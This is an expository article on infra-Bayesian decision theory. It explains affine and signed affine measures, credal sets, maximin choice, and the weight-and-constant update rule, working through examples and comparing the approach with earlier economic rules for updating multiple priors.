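# Affine and signed affine measures in infra-Bayesian theory

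## Background: measures, sets of probabilities and worst-case choice

Infra-Bayesian theory is a mathematical theory of belief and choice for an agent whose world is too complicated to describe exactly. It represents a belief as a set of pairs called affine measures, or a-measures, rather than as the single probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian theory. Each a-measure consists of a measure, which works like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and a number that is added to every expected value. A signed affine measure, or sa-measure, is a more general pair whose measure may take negative values, provided the number is large enough to offset them.

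Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy published the theory in August 2020 as a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. According to *Infra-Bayesianism*, the forum's index page for the subject, the opening post went up on the 26th and the main mathematical post on the 27th. The opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, credits Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel with the writing and filling in the details of the proofs.

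Sets of probabilities were in use before infra-Bayesian theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* lists uses of them in statistics, philosophy and behavioural economics. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) cites Levi (1980) and Walley (1991) as foundations. Kosoy told the podcaster Daniel Filan in 2021 that the main novelty was to connect such sets with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. She and Appel also generalized the sets from distributions to pairs to get a dynamically consistent update rule, meaning that the choice made after an observation agrees with the plan chosen before it.

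In a note added to the first of their 2020 posts, Appel and Kosoy call its notation obsolete and recommend that newcomers instead read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part sequence from 2025. Gelb uses sets of ordinary probability distributions until the last part, which introduces a simpler substitute for the pair. Some results appear only in the 2020 posts.

### Outcomes and measures

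An outcome space X is the set of things that may happen. In small examples it is finite. The general theory allows any compact metric space, which means that outcomes have distances between them and every infinite sequence of outcomes has a subsequence that converges to an outcome in the space. The set of all infinite bit strings is one example.

Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn, and the set of possible outcomes is X = {red, black}. A probability distribution μ might put 0.4 on red and 0.6 on black. A measure m also puts a nonnegative mass on each outcome, but the masses may have any finite total. For example, m might put 0.2 on red and 0.3 on black, which is μ scaled by 1/2. A signed measure may put negative mass on some outcomes, such as 0.5 on red and −0.2 on black. The negative mass of this signed measure, written as a nonnegative number, is 0.2.

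A utility function f gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. Let f be 1 on red and 0.5 on black. The expected value of f under μ is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The same sum makes sense for any measure, signed or not, and the notation for it is m(f):

m(f) = m(red) f(red) + m(black) f(black).

For the measure with masses 0.2 and 0.3, this sum is 0.35, half of 0.7. For the signed measure, it is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. On an infinite space, an integral replaces the sum. So m(f) is a generalized expected value. It is linear in f, so doubling f doubles m(f), and m(f + g) = m(f) + m(g). Kosoy suggested to Filan that one can think of probability distributions as "just gadgets for taking expected values", and the theory mostly uses measures this way. Negative mass causes one problem, which is that a utility function that is nowhere negative can get a negative value. For example, if f is 0 on red and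 1 on black, the signed measure above gives −0.2.

Signed measures on red and black can be plotted as points in a plane, with the mass on red on the horizontal axis and the mass on black on the vertical axis. Every point in the plane is a signed measure. The measures fill the upper right quarter, including its edges. The probability distributions are the points in that quarter whose coordinates add up to 1, and they form the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

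A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because a segment from one horn to the other leaves the crescent. A cone is a set that contains, for each of its points, the entire ray from the origin through that point. In the plane, an infinite wedge with its tip at the origin is a cone. The quarter sheet of measures is a convex cone, so adding two measures, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another measure.

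### Policies and histories

An agent that acts over time alternates between acting and observing, and an outcome is the whole sequence of actions and observations. A history is the part of that sequence that has occurred so far. A policy specifies which action to take after each possible history, and an environment gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. Together, a policy and an environment determine a probability distribution over histories.

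An agent has two levers and a light that shows green or red after each pull. In this environment, the left lever gives green with probability 0.9 and the right lever with probability 0.5. The agent's policy is to pull left first, then left again after green or right after red. Two pulls can produce four histories, and the utility of each history is the fraction of pulls that gave green.

| First pull | Second pull | Probability | Utility | Product |
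|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, green | left, green | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| left, green | left, red | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| left, red | right, green | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| left, red | right, red | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility is 0.88. Suppose the first light is red. Only the last two histories remain possible, and their masses of 0.05 each form a measure with total mass 0.1. They account for 0.025 of the original 0.88. The other 0.855 came from histories that can no longer occur, and the constant in an affine measure holds value of this kind.

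The policies in the 2020 theory are deterministic, meaning they never choose actions at random. Appel and Kosoy argue that a randomizing policy assumes a source of random bits that the rest of the world can neither read nor influence. An agent can instead randomize by using a random number generator in its environment, and its hypotheses can then allow for a generator that is biased, insecure or missing.

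### Credal sets and the worst case

The lever example specified every probability, but often there is no good basis for assigning one. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which no probabilities are assigned. Aryal and colleagues distinguish it from probabilistic uncertainty by whether there are grounds for choosing a prior, the distribution one starts from. Uncertainty about a fair coin toss is probabilistic by this criterion.

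Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and all anyone knows is that at least 30 and at most 45 are red. Let p be the probability of drawing red. A Bayesian would put a prior on the possible values of p. The alternative is to keep them all and assign no weights. The distributions with p anywhere from 0.30 to 0.45 form a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its limit points, here the two ends. If each distribution is plotted as the point (p, 1 − p), the credal set is the part of the segment of all distributions from (0.30, 0.70) to (0.45, 0.55).

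A credal set gives a range of expected values for each option, so choosing requires a further rule. Infra-Bayesian theory uses maximin, which selects the option whose lowest expected value over the set is highest. This lowest value is called the lower expectation, E(f). The following example compares three offers, with payments in units of utility.

| Offer | Value if p = 0.30 | Value if p = 0.45 | Lower expectation | Value under an even prior over p |
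|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if red, 0 if black | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 0 if red, 1 if black | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 either way | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Maximin picks the sure 0.6, while a Bayesian with an even prior over the interval bets on black. In return, the maximin chooser is guaranteed an expected value of at least the chosen option's lower expectation, as long as the true p is in the set.

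Hedging can also raise the lower expectation. Half a bet on red plus half a bet on black pays 0.5 whatever happens, although the average of the two separate lower expectations is only 0.425. For the same reason, mixing can reverse a preference. The sure 0.6 beats the bet on black, but when each is mixed half and half with the bet on red, the mixture with the sure 0.6 has a lower expectation of 0.45 and the mixture with the bet on black has 0.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived this way of choosing from axioms about preferences. One axiom requires preferences to stay the same after mixing with a constant payment, which hedges nothing. It does not require this for mixing with another bet, so it allows the reversal.

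The urn cannot in fact have every p between 0.30 and 0.45. With 100 balls there are sixteen possible make-ups, at 0.30, 0.31 and so on, and sixteen separate points are not a convex set. The interval is their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. Filling in the gaps is harmless under maximin, and the argument takes only a few lines. Let ν be a mixture of distributions μ₁, …, μₙ from the original set, with nonnegative weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. Expected value is linear in the distribution as well as in f, so

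ν(f) = w₁μ₁(f) + … + wₙμₙ(f).

A weighted average is never below the smallest of the numbers averaged, so adding ν cannot lower the worst case. The original distributions are all still in the set, so the worst case cannot rise either. Closing the set also leaves the worst case unchanged. If the information had been that p is strictly greater than 0.30, the bet on red would have values arbitrarily close to 0.30 without reaching it, so 0.30 would be the infimum but not a minimum. Adding the end point makes it a minimum without changing its value. Two sets with the same closed convex hull therefore give the same lower expectation for every f, and the maximin rule ranks options the same way under both.

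### Why an agent would need a set

Appel and Kosoy wanted sets because of non-realizability, the situation in which the truth is missing from an agent's list of hypotheses. An agent is part of its world, which may also contain other agents at least as complex, and an exact hypothesis about all of that would take more computation than the agent has. A set can take less because it can leave parts of the world unspecified. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a world consisting of an endless string of bits, where the agent knows something about one half of the bits. If the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0, the corresponding set contains all distributions that give this probability 1, whatever they imply about the odd-numbered bits, which might follow a pattern that no computer could reproduce. The set is easy to describe, and it contains the truth whenever the even-numbered bits really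 are 0.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example of how badly an agent can predict with a single wrong hypothesis class. The agent assumes that it is watching flips of a coin with a fixed, unknown bias, and initially considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). The actual sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After seven flips the agent gives heads a probability of 6/9, and eight tails follow. After fifteen it gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 0.65, and sixteen heads follow. More data does not help, because each run of errors is longer than the one before.

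A reader of Gelb's post questioned whether size is the real obstacle, since a learner can sometimes identify a function that it could never compute. Suppose the unknown function returns either the size of the largest fully connected group of points in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can ask about a network of n points in which every pair is connected. The answer will be n in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone replied under the post, accepting the example but calling such cases contrived. The reply said it is still extremely implausible that a class of hypotheses could be one that people could write down, that an agent could feasibly learn, and that contained an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though it makes non-realizability a judgment about practical agents rather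 than a theorem that covers every learner.

Gelb also gives a case in which the set changes the decision. Omega, a very good predictor, will ask a bettor one of two yes-or-no questions. The bettor wins $1.10 for a correct answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may decline to bet. All four combinations of true answers are equally likely. Bob, a Bayesian, gives himself an even chance on whichever question comes up, expects to gain 5 cents, and bets. But his two planned answers are both right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can pick a question that he gets wrong. His real expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a set that includes every way in which Omega's choice of question might depend on the true answers. Whatever she plans to answer, some member of the set gives her an expected loss, so she declines. Bob could also avoid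 this loss by giving up his assumption that his answers have no bearing on the truth, but he would then have an odd picture of cause and effect. If a coin toss chose the question, Ingrid would be turning down an expected gain of 5 cents a round.

An infra-Bayesian agent applies worst-case choice only inside each hypothesis. If it treated everything as unknown, worst-case choice would be hopeless, because some conceivable disaster could spoil any plan. Kosoy explained to Filan that the agent has an ordinary prior over many sets and uses it to average their lower expectations. If the urn's interval from 0.30 to 0.45 has weight 0.8, and the hypothesis that p could be anything from 0 to 1 has weight 0.2, the bet on black is worth 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.44. Equivalently, one can take every pair of p values, one from each interval, and average each pair with the same weights. The results form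 a single set from 0.24 to 0.56, and the worst case for black is again 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.

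## Why a belief needs a weight and a constant after an observation

An agent with a single probability distribution uses Bayes' rule to update on an observation. It drops the outcomes that the observation rules out and divides the remaining masses by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. In the lever example, this turns the two masses of 0.05 that remain after a red light into 0.5 each. The agent can also forget the 0.855 of expected utility from histories that start with a green light. Neither step changes which lever it pulls second, because the divisor and the forgotten value are the same for both levers.

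The divisor and the forgotten value can differ between distributions in a set, and maximin compares those distributions with one another. Appel and Kosoy therefore keep both numbers for each distribution, the divisor as a weight and the forgotten value as a constant.

### The weight

Suppose a set contains two distributions, A and B. A gives some observation probability 0.5, and B gives it probability 0.01. If the agent makes that observation and conditions A and B separately, both end up with total mass 1. The new set no longer shows that A gave the observation fifty times the probability that B did.

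Economists call this procedure full Bayesian updating. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, illustrates its drawback with a saver, Kate, who asks three experts whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink. The experts give probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12 that it will not grow, and a rise in unemployment then rules out growth. Under full Bayesian updating, Kate still treats all three experts alike. The best-known alternative, maximum likelihood updating, keeps only the expert who said 11/12, even though 5/6 is nearly as high. Kovach's rule keeps every distribution that assigned the event at least a chosen fraction of the highest probability. Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, instead shrinks the whole set part of the way towards the members that assigned the event the highest probability.

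Appel and Kosoy leave out the division by the observation's probability, so A becomes a measure with total mass 0.5 and B a measure with total mass 0.01. Each measure is an ordinary conditional distribution multiplied by a scale λ, and the two scales preserve the fiftyfold difference.

However, weights alone would mislead a maximin agent. Suppose the agent must choose between an east door and a west door after the observation. East has a conditional expected utility of 0.2 under A and 0.9 under B, and west has 0.8 under A and 0.1 under B. If the observation had not occurred, the agent would have expected a utility of 0.6 under either distribution.

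| Method | East under A and B | West under A and B | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition separately | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.1 | east, 0.2 against 0.1 |
| Keep the weights | 0.1 and 0.009 | 0.4 and 0.001 | east, 0.009 against 0.001 |
| Keep the weights and add constants | 0.4 and 0.603 | 0.7 and 0.595 | west, 0.595 against 0.4 |

With weights but no constants, B gives the worst case for both doors because its small mass makes its numbers small. B alone therefore determines the choice, even though it fitted the observation fifty times worse than A. Its numbers leave out the expected utility from outcomes without the observation, which was 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594, nearly all of B's total. For A, the corresponding amount is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Adding these constants gives the last row, which contains exactly the numbers the agent would have calculated for its complete plans before observing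 anything.

### The constant

Appel and Kosoy introduce the constant with an example in which the weights are equal and so cannot help. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". Its set contains two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS. COPY gives a reward of 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS gives 0.5 after tails, whatever the agent says, and after heads it gives 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

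The agent has four policies, since it can plan either word for each side of the coin. Each entry in the table averages the rewards after heads and after tails.

| Policy | Expected utility in COPY | Expected utility in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

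Maximin selects "always tails". If the coin then comes up heads, saying "heads" would earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so an agent that conditions each environment separately is indifferent. Keeping the weights does not break the tie, because both environments give heads probability 0.5 and every reward is halved.

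The agent had planned to say "tails" after tails. The constants are the value of that half of the plan, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With the constants added, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails", as planned.

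The argument is general. Let a be what the agent does after the observation, and let i run over the members of its set. The expected utility of the whole plan under member i is

Vᵢ(a) = onᵢ(a) + offᵢ,

where onᵢ(a) comes from outcomes that fit the observation and offᵢ comes from all the others. Since a takes effect only after the observation, offᵢ does not depend on it. An agent that has kept the unnormalized measure and the constant can still compute every Vᵢ(a) and find the smallest one, so it ranks its options exactly as it did in advance. This is the dynamic consistency that Appel and Kosoy require. If two policies differ only after some history, and one of them looks better once that history has occurred, then it must also have looked better from the start.

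Only differences between constants affect the choice. If REVERSE HEADS paid 1 after tails, both constants would be 0.5, and the agent would be indifferent between "heads" and "tails" both before and after seeing heads.

The constants also depend on what the agent planned to say if the other side came up. Suppose it had foolishly planned to say "heads" after tails. The constants would then be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" would have a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" a worst case of 0, so "heads" is now better. The table shows the same ranking, with "always heads" above "say the opposite". What the agent should say after heads therefore depends on what it would have said after tails.

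### Earlier rules for updating a set of priors

Economists had worked on this problem for decades, calling it updating with multiple priors. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) illustrates it with a puzzle that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. An urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other eighty are red and yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is not, the bettor chooses black or red and wins 1 for the right colour. If it is yellow, the bettor receives a fixed payment of 0 in one version and 1 in the other.

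When yellow pays 0, people planning ahead typically choose black, which has a known chance of 1/3. When yellow pays 1, they typically choose red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of 2/3. Maximin reproduces both choices if the probability of red, α, can be anything from 1/4 to 5/12 and the probability of yellow is 2/3 − α. Once the bettor hears "not yellow", the two versions offer the same bets on red and black. Any rule that ignores what yellow would have paid must then select the same bet in both versions, which contradicts one of the two plans.

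| | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before the draw | black, 1/3 against 1/4 | red, 2/3 against 7/12 |
| Full Bayesian updating | black, 4/9 against 3/7 | black, 4/9 against 3/7 |
| Maximum likelihood updating | red, 5/9 against 4/9 | red, 5/9 against 4/9 |
| Weights and constants | black, 1/3 against 1/4 | red, 2/3 against 7/12 |

In the last row, the constant is 0 when yellow pays nothing and 2/3 − α when yellow pays 1. When yellow pays 1, a bet on red comes to α + (2/3 − α) = 2/3 for every α, while a bet on black comes to 1 − α, which may be as low as 7/12.

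Decision theorists use "consequentialism" for the principle that a choice after an event should not depend on what would have happened otherwise. The word has a different meaning in ethics. According to Hanany and Klibanoff, several authors have shown that consequentialism and dynamic consistency, together with standard assumptions, imply a single prior updated by Bayes' rule. Anyone who wants to use sets of priors must therefore drop consequentialism, dynamic consistency or at least one of the standard assumptions.

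Pires's *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002) gives up dynamic consistency and defends full Bayesian updating. On this view, a cautious person should keep a prior unless they are sure it is wrong, even if that prior gave the event a very low probability.

Epstein and Schneider (2003) also update every prior, but they restrict which sets of priors are allowed. They proved that maximin preferences of this kind are dynamically consistent if and only if each set of priors is rectangular and the agent updates it prior by prior. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the next observation with other members' conditional probabilities for what follows. The set containing COPY and REVERSE HEADS is not rectangular. Making it rectangular requires adding an environment that works like COPY after heads and like REVERSE HEADS after tails, and another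 that does the opposite. "Always tails" earns only 0.25 in the first of these, so its worst case drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the same as for matching the coin. The agent is now indifferent before the toss as well as after heads, so its plan agrees with its later choice, but this is because enlarging the set changed the plan.

The same repair loses information in Ellsberg's urn. At α = 1/4, "not yellow" has probability 7/12, and black then has conditional probability 4/7. At α = 5/12, these are 3/4 and 4/9. Combining them freely lets the probability of black range from 7/27 to 3/7, although exactly a third of the balls are black. When yellow pays 1, the plan now favours black, at 7/12, over the typical choice of red, at 4/7. A set is also rectangular only relative to a particular order of observations. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) points out that Epstein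 and Schneider had to limit which events the agent can update on.

This restriction is harder to accept in games with several players. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) gives an example in which player 1 chooses L, R or O. Player 2 is almost certain of R but allows a probability of up to ε to fall on any of the three. O ends the game and gives player 2 a payoff of −1. Otherwise player 2, without knowing whether player 1 chose L or R, chooses between M, which yields 101 against R and 0 against L, and N, which yields 100 against R and 101 against L. Before the game, the worst case puts ε on O, where player 2's choice makes no difference, so M looks better. Once player 2 knows that player 1 did not choose O, the worst case for M puts ε on L. If ε is greater than 1/102, player 2 abandons the plan to play M and plays it with a probability of only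 1/102. A rectangular set would remove this conflict. Aryal and Stauber then add a third player, who has different information but shares player 2's beliefs about player 1, and show that a set that is rectangular for player 2 cannot also be rectangular for player 3.

Hanany and Klibanoff's 2007 solution keeps arbitrary credal sets and gives up consequentialism. Their rules apply Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, depending on which options were available and which plan the agent chose. In the urn, the conditional probability of black can lie between 1/2 and 4/7 when yellow pays 0, and between 4/9 and 1/2 when yellow pays 1. A probability of exactly 1/2 works in both versions, but adding an option can rule out any shared value. If the bettor can also take a sure 19/36 whenever the ball is not yellow, the best plans stay the same, but preserving them requires a probability of black of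 at least 19/36 in the first version and at most 17/36 in the second. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that if a rule produces ordinary sets of distributions and ignores which options were available, it cannot keep the best plan best in every problem.

These rules guarantee only that the best plan stays best. Hanany and Klibanoff also show that no ordinary set of conditional distributions can always preserve the ranking of the other options. In the urn example, suppose every option pays 1 on yellow, and write an option as its payments on black and red. Before the draw, (5, 3) is among the best options in a certain menu. For it to remain best after "not yellow", the lowest conditional probability of black must be exactly 4/7, because at any other value either (4.25, 4) or (5.75, 2) would be better. Before the draw, (6.75, 0) and (4, 3) also had the same worst-case expected payment, 2.5, but at 4/7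 the first is worth 27/7 and the second only 25/7.

This result does not apply to affine measures, because they are not ordinary distributions. For each α, the affine measure has a mass of 1/3 on black, a mass of α on red, and a constant of 2/3 − α. Both options are still worth 2.5 at worst. However, the updated preferences can violate the 1989 axiom about mixing with a constant payment. If the bettor mixes each option half and half with a constant payment of 3 for any ball that is not yellow, the worst case of (6.75, 0) falls to about 2.42 and that of (4, 3) to about 2.33, so the options are no longer tied.

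A co-creator of infra-Bayesian theory wrote in a forum reply that a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler already contained the correct update rule in an equivalent form. This is partly right. According to Pires, the 1993 paper defines a family of rules in which one fixes an act h for the case where the event does not occur, then compares any two options by completing both with h and checking which was better in advance. If h is the agent's own plan for that case, this is the comparison that the constant makes possible.

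But Gilboa and Schmeidler recommended a different h, the best possible prize. Their agent evaluates options as if it would have received that prize had the event not occurred, which they considered suitably pessimistic. This choice of h leads to maximum likelihood updating, though Cheng adds that the correspondence holds only for a special class of maximin preferences. In Ellsberg's urn, it makes the agent abandon its plan to choose black when yellow pays 0. According to Hanany and Klibanoff, work by Machina and Schmeidler from 1992 uses the agent's actual plan as h. So the comparison was in the literature by 1993, though Gilboa and Schmeidler's favoured rule is not the infra-Bayesian one. Appel and Kosoy added a belief, represented as a set of pairs, that yields this comparison after any observation.

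| Approach | Kept | Given up |
|---|---|---|
| Pires | every prior, consequentialism | dynamic consistency |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), with the best prize | consequentialism | the less likely priors, dynamic consistency |
| Epstein and Schneider | every prior, consequentialism, dynamic consistency | sets that are not rectangular |
| Hanany and Klibanoff | any credal set, the best plan | some priors, consequentialism, the ranking of other options |
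| Appel and Kosoy | any credal set, every prior, the whole ranking | consequentialism, ordinary distributions after the update |

### Whether consistency is worth having

A reader of the 2020 post asked why an agent that has seen heads should defer to its earlier self, since it could as easily conclude that the earlier self was wrong. The reader sharpened the example by having REVERSE HEADS give a reward of 0.1, instead of 0, for saying "heads" after heads. Matching the coin is then worth 0.3 at worst, and "always tails" is still the best plan at 0.5. But after heads, saying "heads" earns either 1 or 0.1, while saying "tails" earns either 0 or 1. The worst reward is now strictly better for "heads", yet an agent that uses the constants still says "tails".

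Kosoy replied that the same question arises for Bayes' rule, because a prior is subjective and nothing forces a later self to respect it. If the earlier self could enforce its opinions, the agent would update a single distribution by Bayes' rule and a set by the new rule. She added that guarantees about learning algorithms are defined relative to the prior, so an algorithm built to meet them should stay consistent with it. She acknowledged that an earlier self may have reason to trust a later self's reasoning more than its own, for instance because the later self will have run more computations. But if the agent treats the results of those computations as evidence, the usual rule applies again.

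Appel answered with questions about counterfactual mugging. In this thought experiment, a predictor tosses a coin and asks for money if it lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor has promised a larger prize to anyone who would have paid. Appel asked whether the reader would pay in a single round or in repeated rounds, and whether they would buy a way to commit to paying if told about the game beforehand.

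In the sharpened example, an agent that ignores the plan and conditions each environment separately says "heads" after heads and "tails" after tails, and its guarantee is 0.3. If it had to speak without seeing the coin, it would say "tails" and its guarantee would be 0.5. It would therefore give up as much as 0.2 to avoid seeing the coin. Hanany and Klibanoff give this aversion to free information as one reason to want dynamic consistency. Another reason they give is that inconsistent agents can end up with choices that are worse in every case. In the urn where yellow pays 1, a bettor who uses full Bayesian updating would pay up to 1/12 not to hear whether the ball is yellow.

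This is a good answer for an agent that wants the best guaranteed expected utility over its whole course of action, but it does not show that someone who cares only about the worst case from now on is making a mistake. In COPY, the reader's choice earns 1 instead of 0 once the coin has landed heads.

The same reader asked why the theory takes the worst case over expected utilities and not over individual outcomes. Appel replied that an agent using the worst individual outcome would put all its effort into avoiding the worst outcomes. In the sharpened example, that agent would match the coin, because the worst single reward from matching is 0.1 and not 0, but it would ignore the one probability it knows, that the coin is fair.

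In a harder case from Kovach, an urn contains red, blue and yellow balls, and the set of priors comes from three distributions, which give red, blue and yellow probabilities of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.10, 0.30, 0.60). A bet pays 1 if its colour is drawn and nothing otherwise, so a bet on blue is worth 0.2 at worst and a bet on red 0.1. The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. Kovach considers it reasonable to put less trust in the distribution that made yellow likely, and then to prefer red. An agent that uses weights and constants still prefers blue. Neither bet pays on yellow, so the constants are all 0, and the distribution that gave "not yellow" a probability of only 0.4 still sets the worst case for red. A weight records how well a distribution predicted the observation, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the influence of one that predicted badly. An agent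 that wants evidence to discredit hypotheses in this way can put a prior over several sets, but within a single set it keeps to the plan it made before the observation.

Another reader questioned requiring full dynamic consistency of agents with limited computing power, since such agents sometimes change their picture of the world fundamentally and irreversibly. The reader thought the strongest arguments for consistency, in which someone exploits the agent through a series of bets, depend on the agent returning to something like its starting position. The reader asked whether one could formalize a weaker requirement, under which the agent does not lose too much through inconsistency. Kosoy saw no need to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets, though she expected practical algorithms to use simplified updates. For example, she suspected that an agent in some environments could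 forget everything except the current state and lose only a limited amount of expected utility. The reader replied that people are not dynamically consistent, that AI systems may need to model how human values change, and that consistency might be worth computing only when exploiters are present to punish its absence. Appel said that they were looking for relaxations and would find them extremely interesting.

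The reader is right that exact constants demand a lot of the agent. It must know how much utility it would have received, under every member of its set, in all the branches that did not occur, and the constants change if its utility function changes. And if the agent revises its list of possible outcomes, a rule for discarding outcomes from a fixed list no longer tells it what to do. The claim about returning to the starting position is weaker, because the agent in the sharpened coin example lowers its guarantee in a single round even though nobody exploits it. So the case for consistency is strong for an agent with a fixed outcome space and enough memory, but an approximate rule may be the most that an agent still revising its concepts can use. The author who credited Gilboa and Schmeidler also doubted that a good update rule had been strictly necessary, and thought that good learning algorithms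 matter more in practice.

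## Defining and evaluating affine and signed affine measures

An affine measure, or a-measure, is a pair (m, b) of a measure m on the outcome space and a constant b of at least 0. It gives a utility function f the value

m(f) + b.

Any measure is a probability distribution μ multiplied by its total mass λ, so one can also write the pair as (λμ, b) and its value as λμ(f) + b. Aryal and colleagues use this form in their implementation and call b the offset. In the lever example, after a red light, λ is 0.1, μ(f) is 0.25 and b is 0.855, so the value is still 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.855 = 0.88.

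With only two outcomes, red and black, three numbers specify a pair. The notation (0.2, 0.5; 0.3) means a mass of 0.2 on red, a mass of 0.5 on black and a constant of 0.3.

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and m(f) + b has that form. Under (0.2, 0.5; 0.3), a bet that pays 1 on red and 0 on black has the value 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Halving the payment reduces the value to 0.4, because the constant stays the same. If f is the same number c on every outcome, the value is λc + b, a straight line in c with slope λ and intercept b. The values of all utility functions between 0 and 1 therefore lie between b and λ + b, or between 0.3 and 1 for this pair.

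The same formula is linear in the pair (m, b) when f is fixed. Doubling both m and b doubles the value, and the value of a sum of two pairs is the sum of their values. This confused at least one reader of the 2020 post. With the two outcomes red and black, the formula is the dot product of (m(red), m(black), b) with (f(red), f(black), 1), so each utility function gives a direction along which one can measure pairs.

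### The lower expectation of a set

The lower expectation of a set of pairs is

E(f) = inf (m(f) + b),

where the infimum runs over all pairs (m, b) in the set. For a finite set, it is simply the smallest value. Take the set containing P = (0.5, 0.5; 0) and Q = (0.1, 0.6; 0.3).

| Utility on red and black | Value under P | Value under Q | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
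| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35 | 0.25 |

A bet that pays s on red is worth 0.5s under P and 0.1s + 0.3 under Q. The lower expectation is the smaller of these values, so it comes from Q for a full bet (s = 1) and from P for half a bet (s = 0.5). Halving the bet therefore lowers it from 0.4 to 0.25, not to 0.2. With a credal set, every constant is 0, so halving the bet halves all the values and the same measure still gives the lowest one. Here the two values are equal at s = 0.75, so the lower expectation rises by 0.5 per unit of payment up to that point and by 0.1 per unit beyond it.

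Lower expectations are always concave in the utility function. When two utility functions are mixed equally, each pair gives the mixture the average of the values it gives the two functions, and each of those values is at least the corresponding lower expectation. The lower expectation of the mixture is therefore at least the average of the two lower expectations. The same argument works for any other weights.

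Kosoy pointed out that concave expectations are a fairly general way to add risk aversion to decision theory. She was answering a reader who worried that a belief should also reflect reality, and that one object might not be able to do both. The worry is reasonable, because we can't tell from the lower expectation alone whether a bend comes from the agent's knowledge or its risk aversion. In this example, the bend comes from the 0.3 already guaranteed under Q, which keeps Q from being the worst case until the payoff depends heavily on red.

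### Other ways to combine the values

Another reader suggested studying two alternatives to the worst-case rule. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst values. Savage's minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret under a distribution is how far it falls short of the best available option under that distribution.

Kosoy defends worst-case reasoning because it comes with a guarantee. If the true environment satisfies one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn hypotheses of that kind, in the long run the agent gets at least the expected utility that the hypothesis guarantees. Best-case reasoning has no comparable guarantee. She also says that minimax regret reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function.

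The urn with between 30% and 45% red balls illustrates the constant's role in this reduction. The best of the three offers is worth 0.70 at p = 0.30 and 0.60 at p = 0.45. Each distribution's constant is 1 minus the value of its best offer, which gives 0.30 at the lower end and 0.40 at the upper end. Regret is largest at one of the two ends, so only those need checking.

| Offer | Largest regret | Value at p = 0.30, plus 0.30 | Value at p = 0.45, plus 0.40 | Worst case |
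|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Bet on black | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
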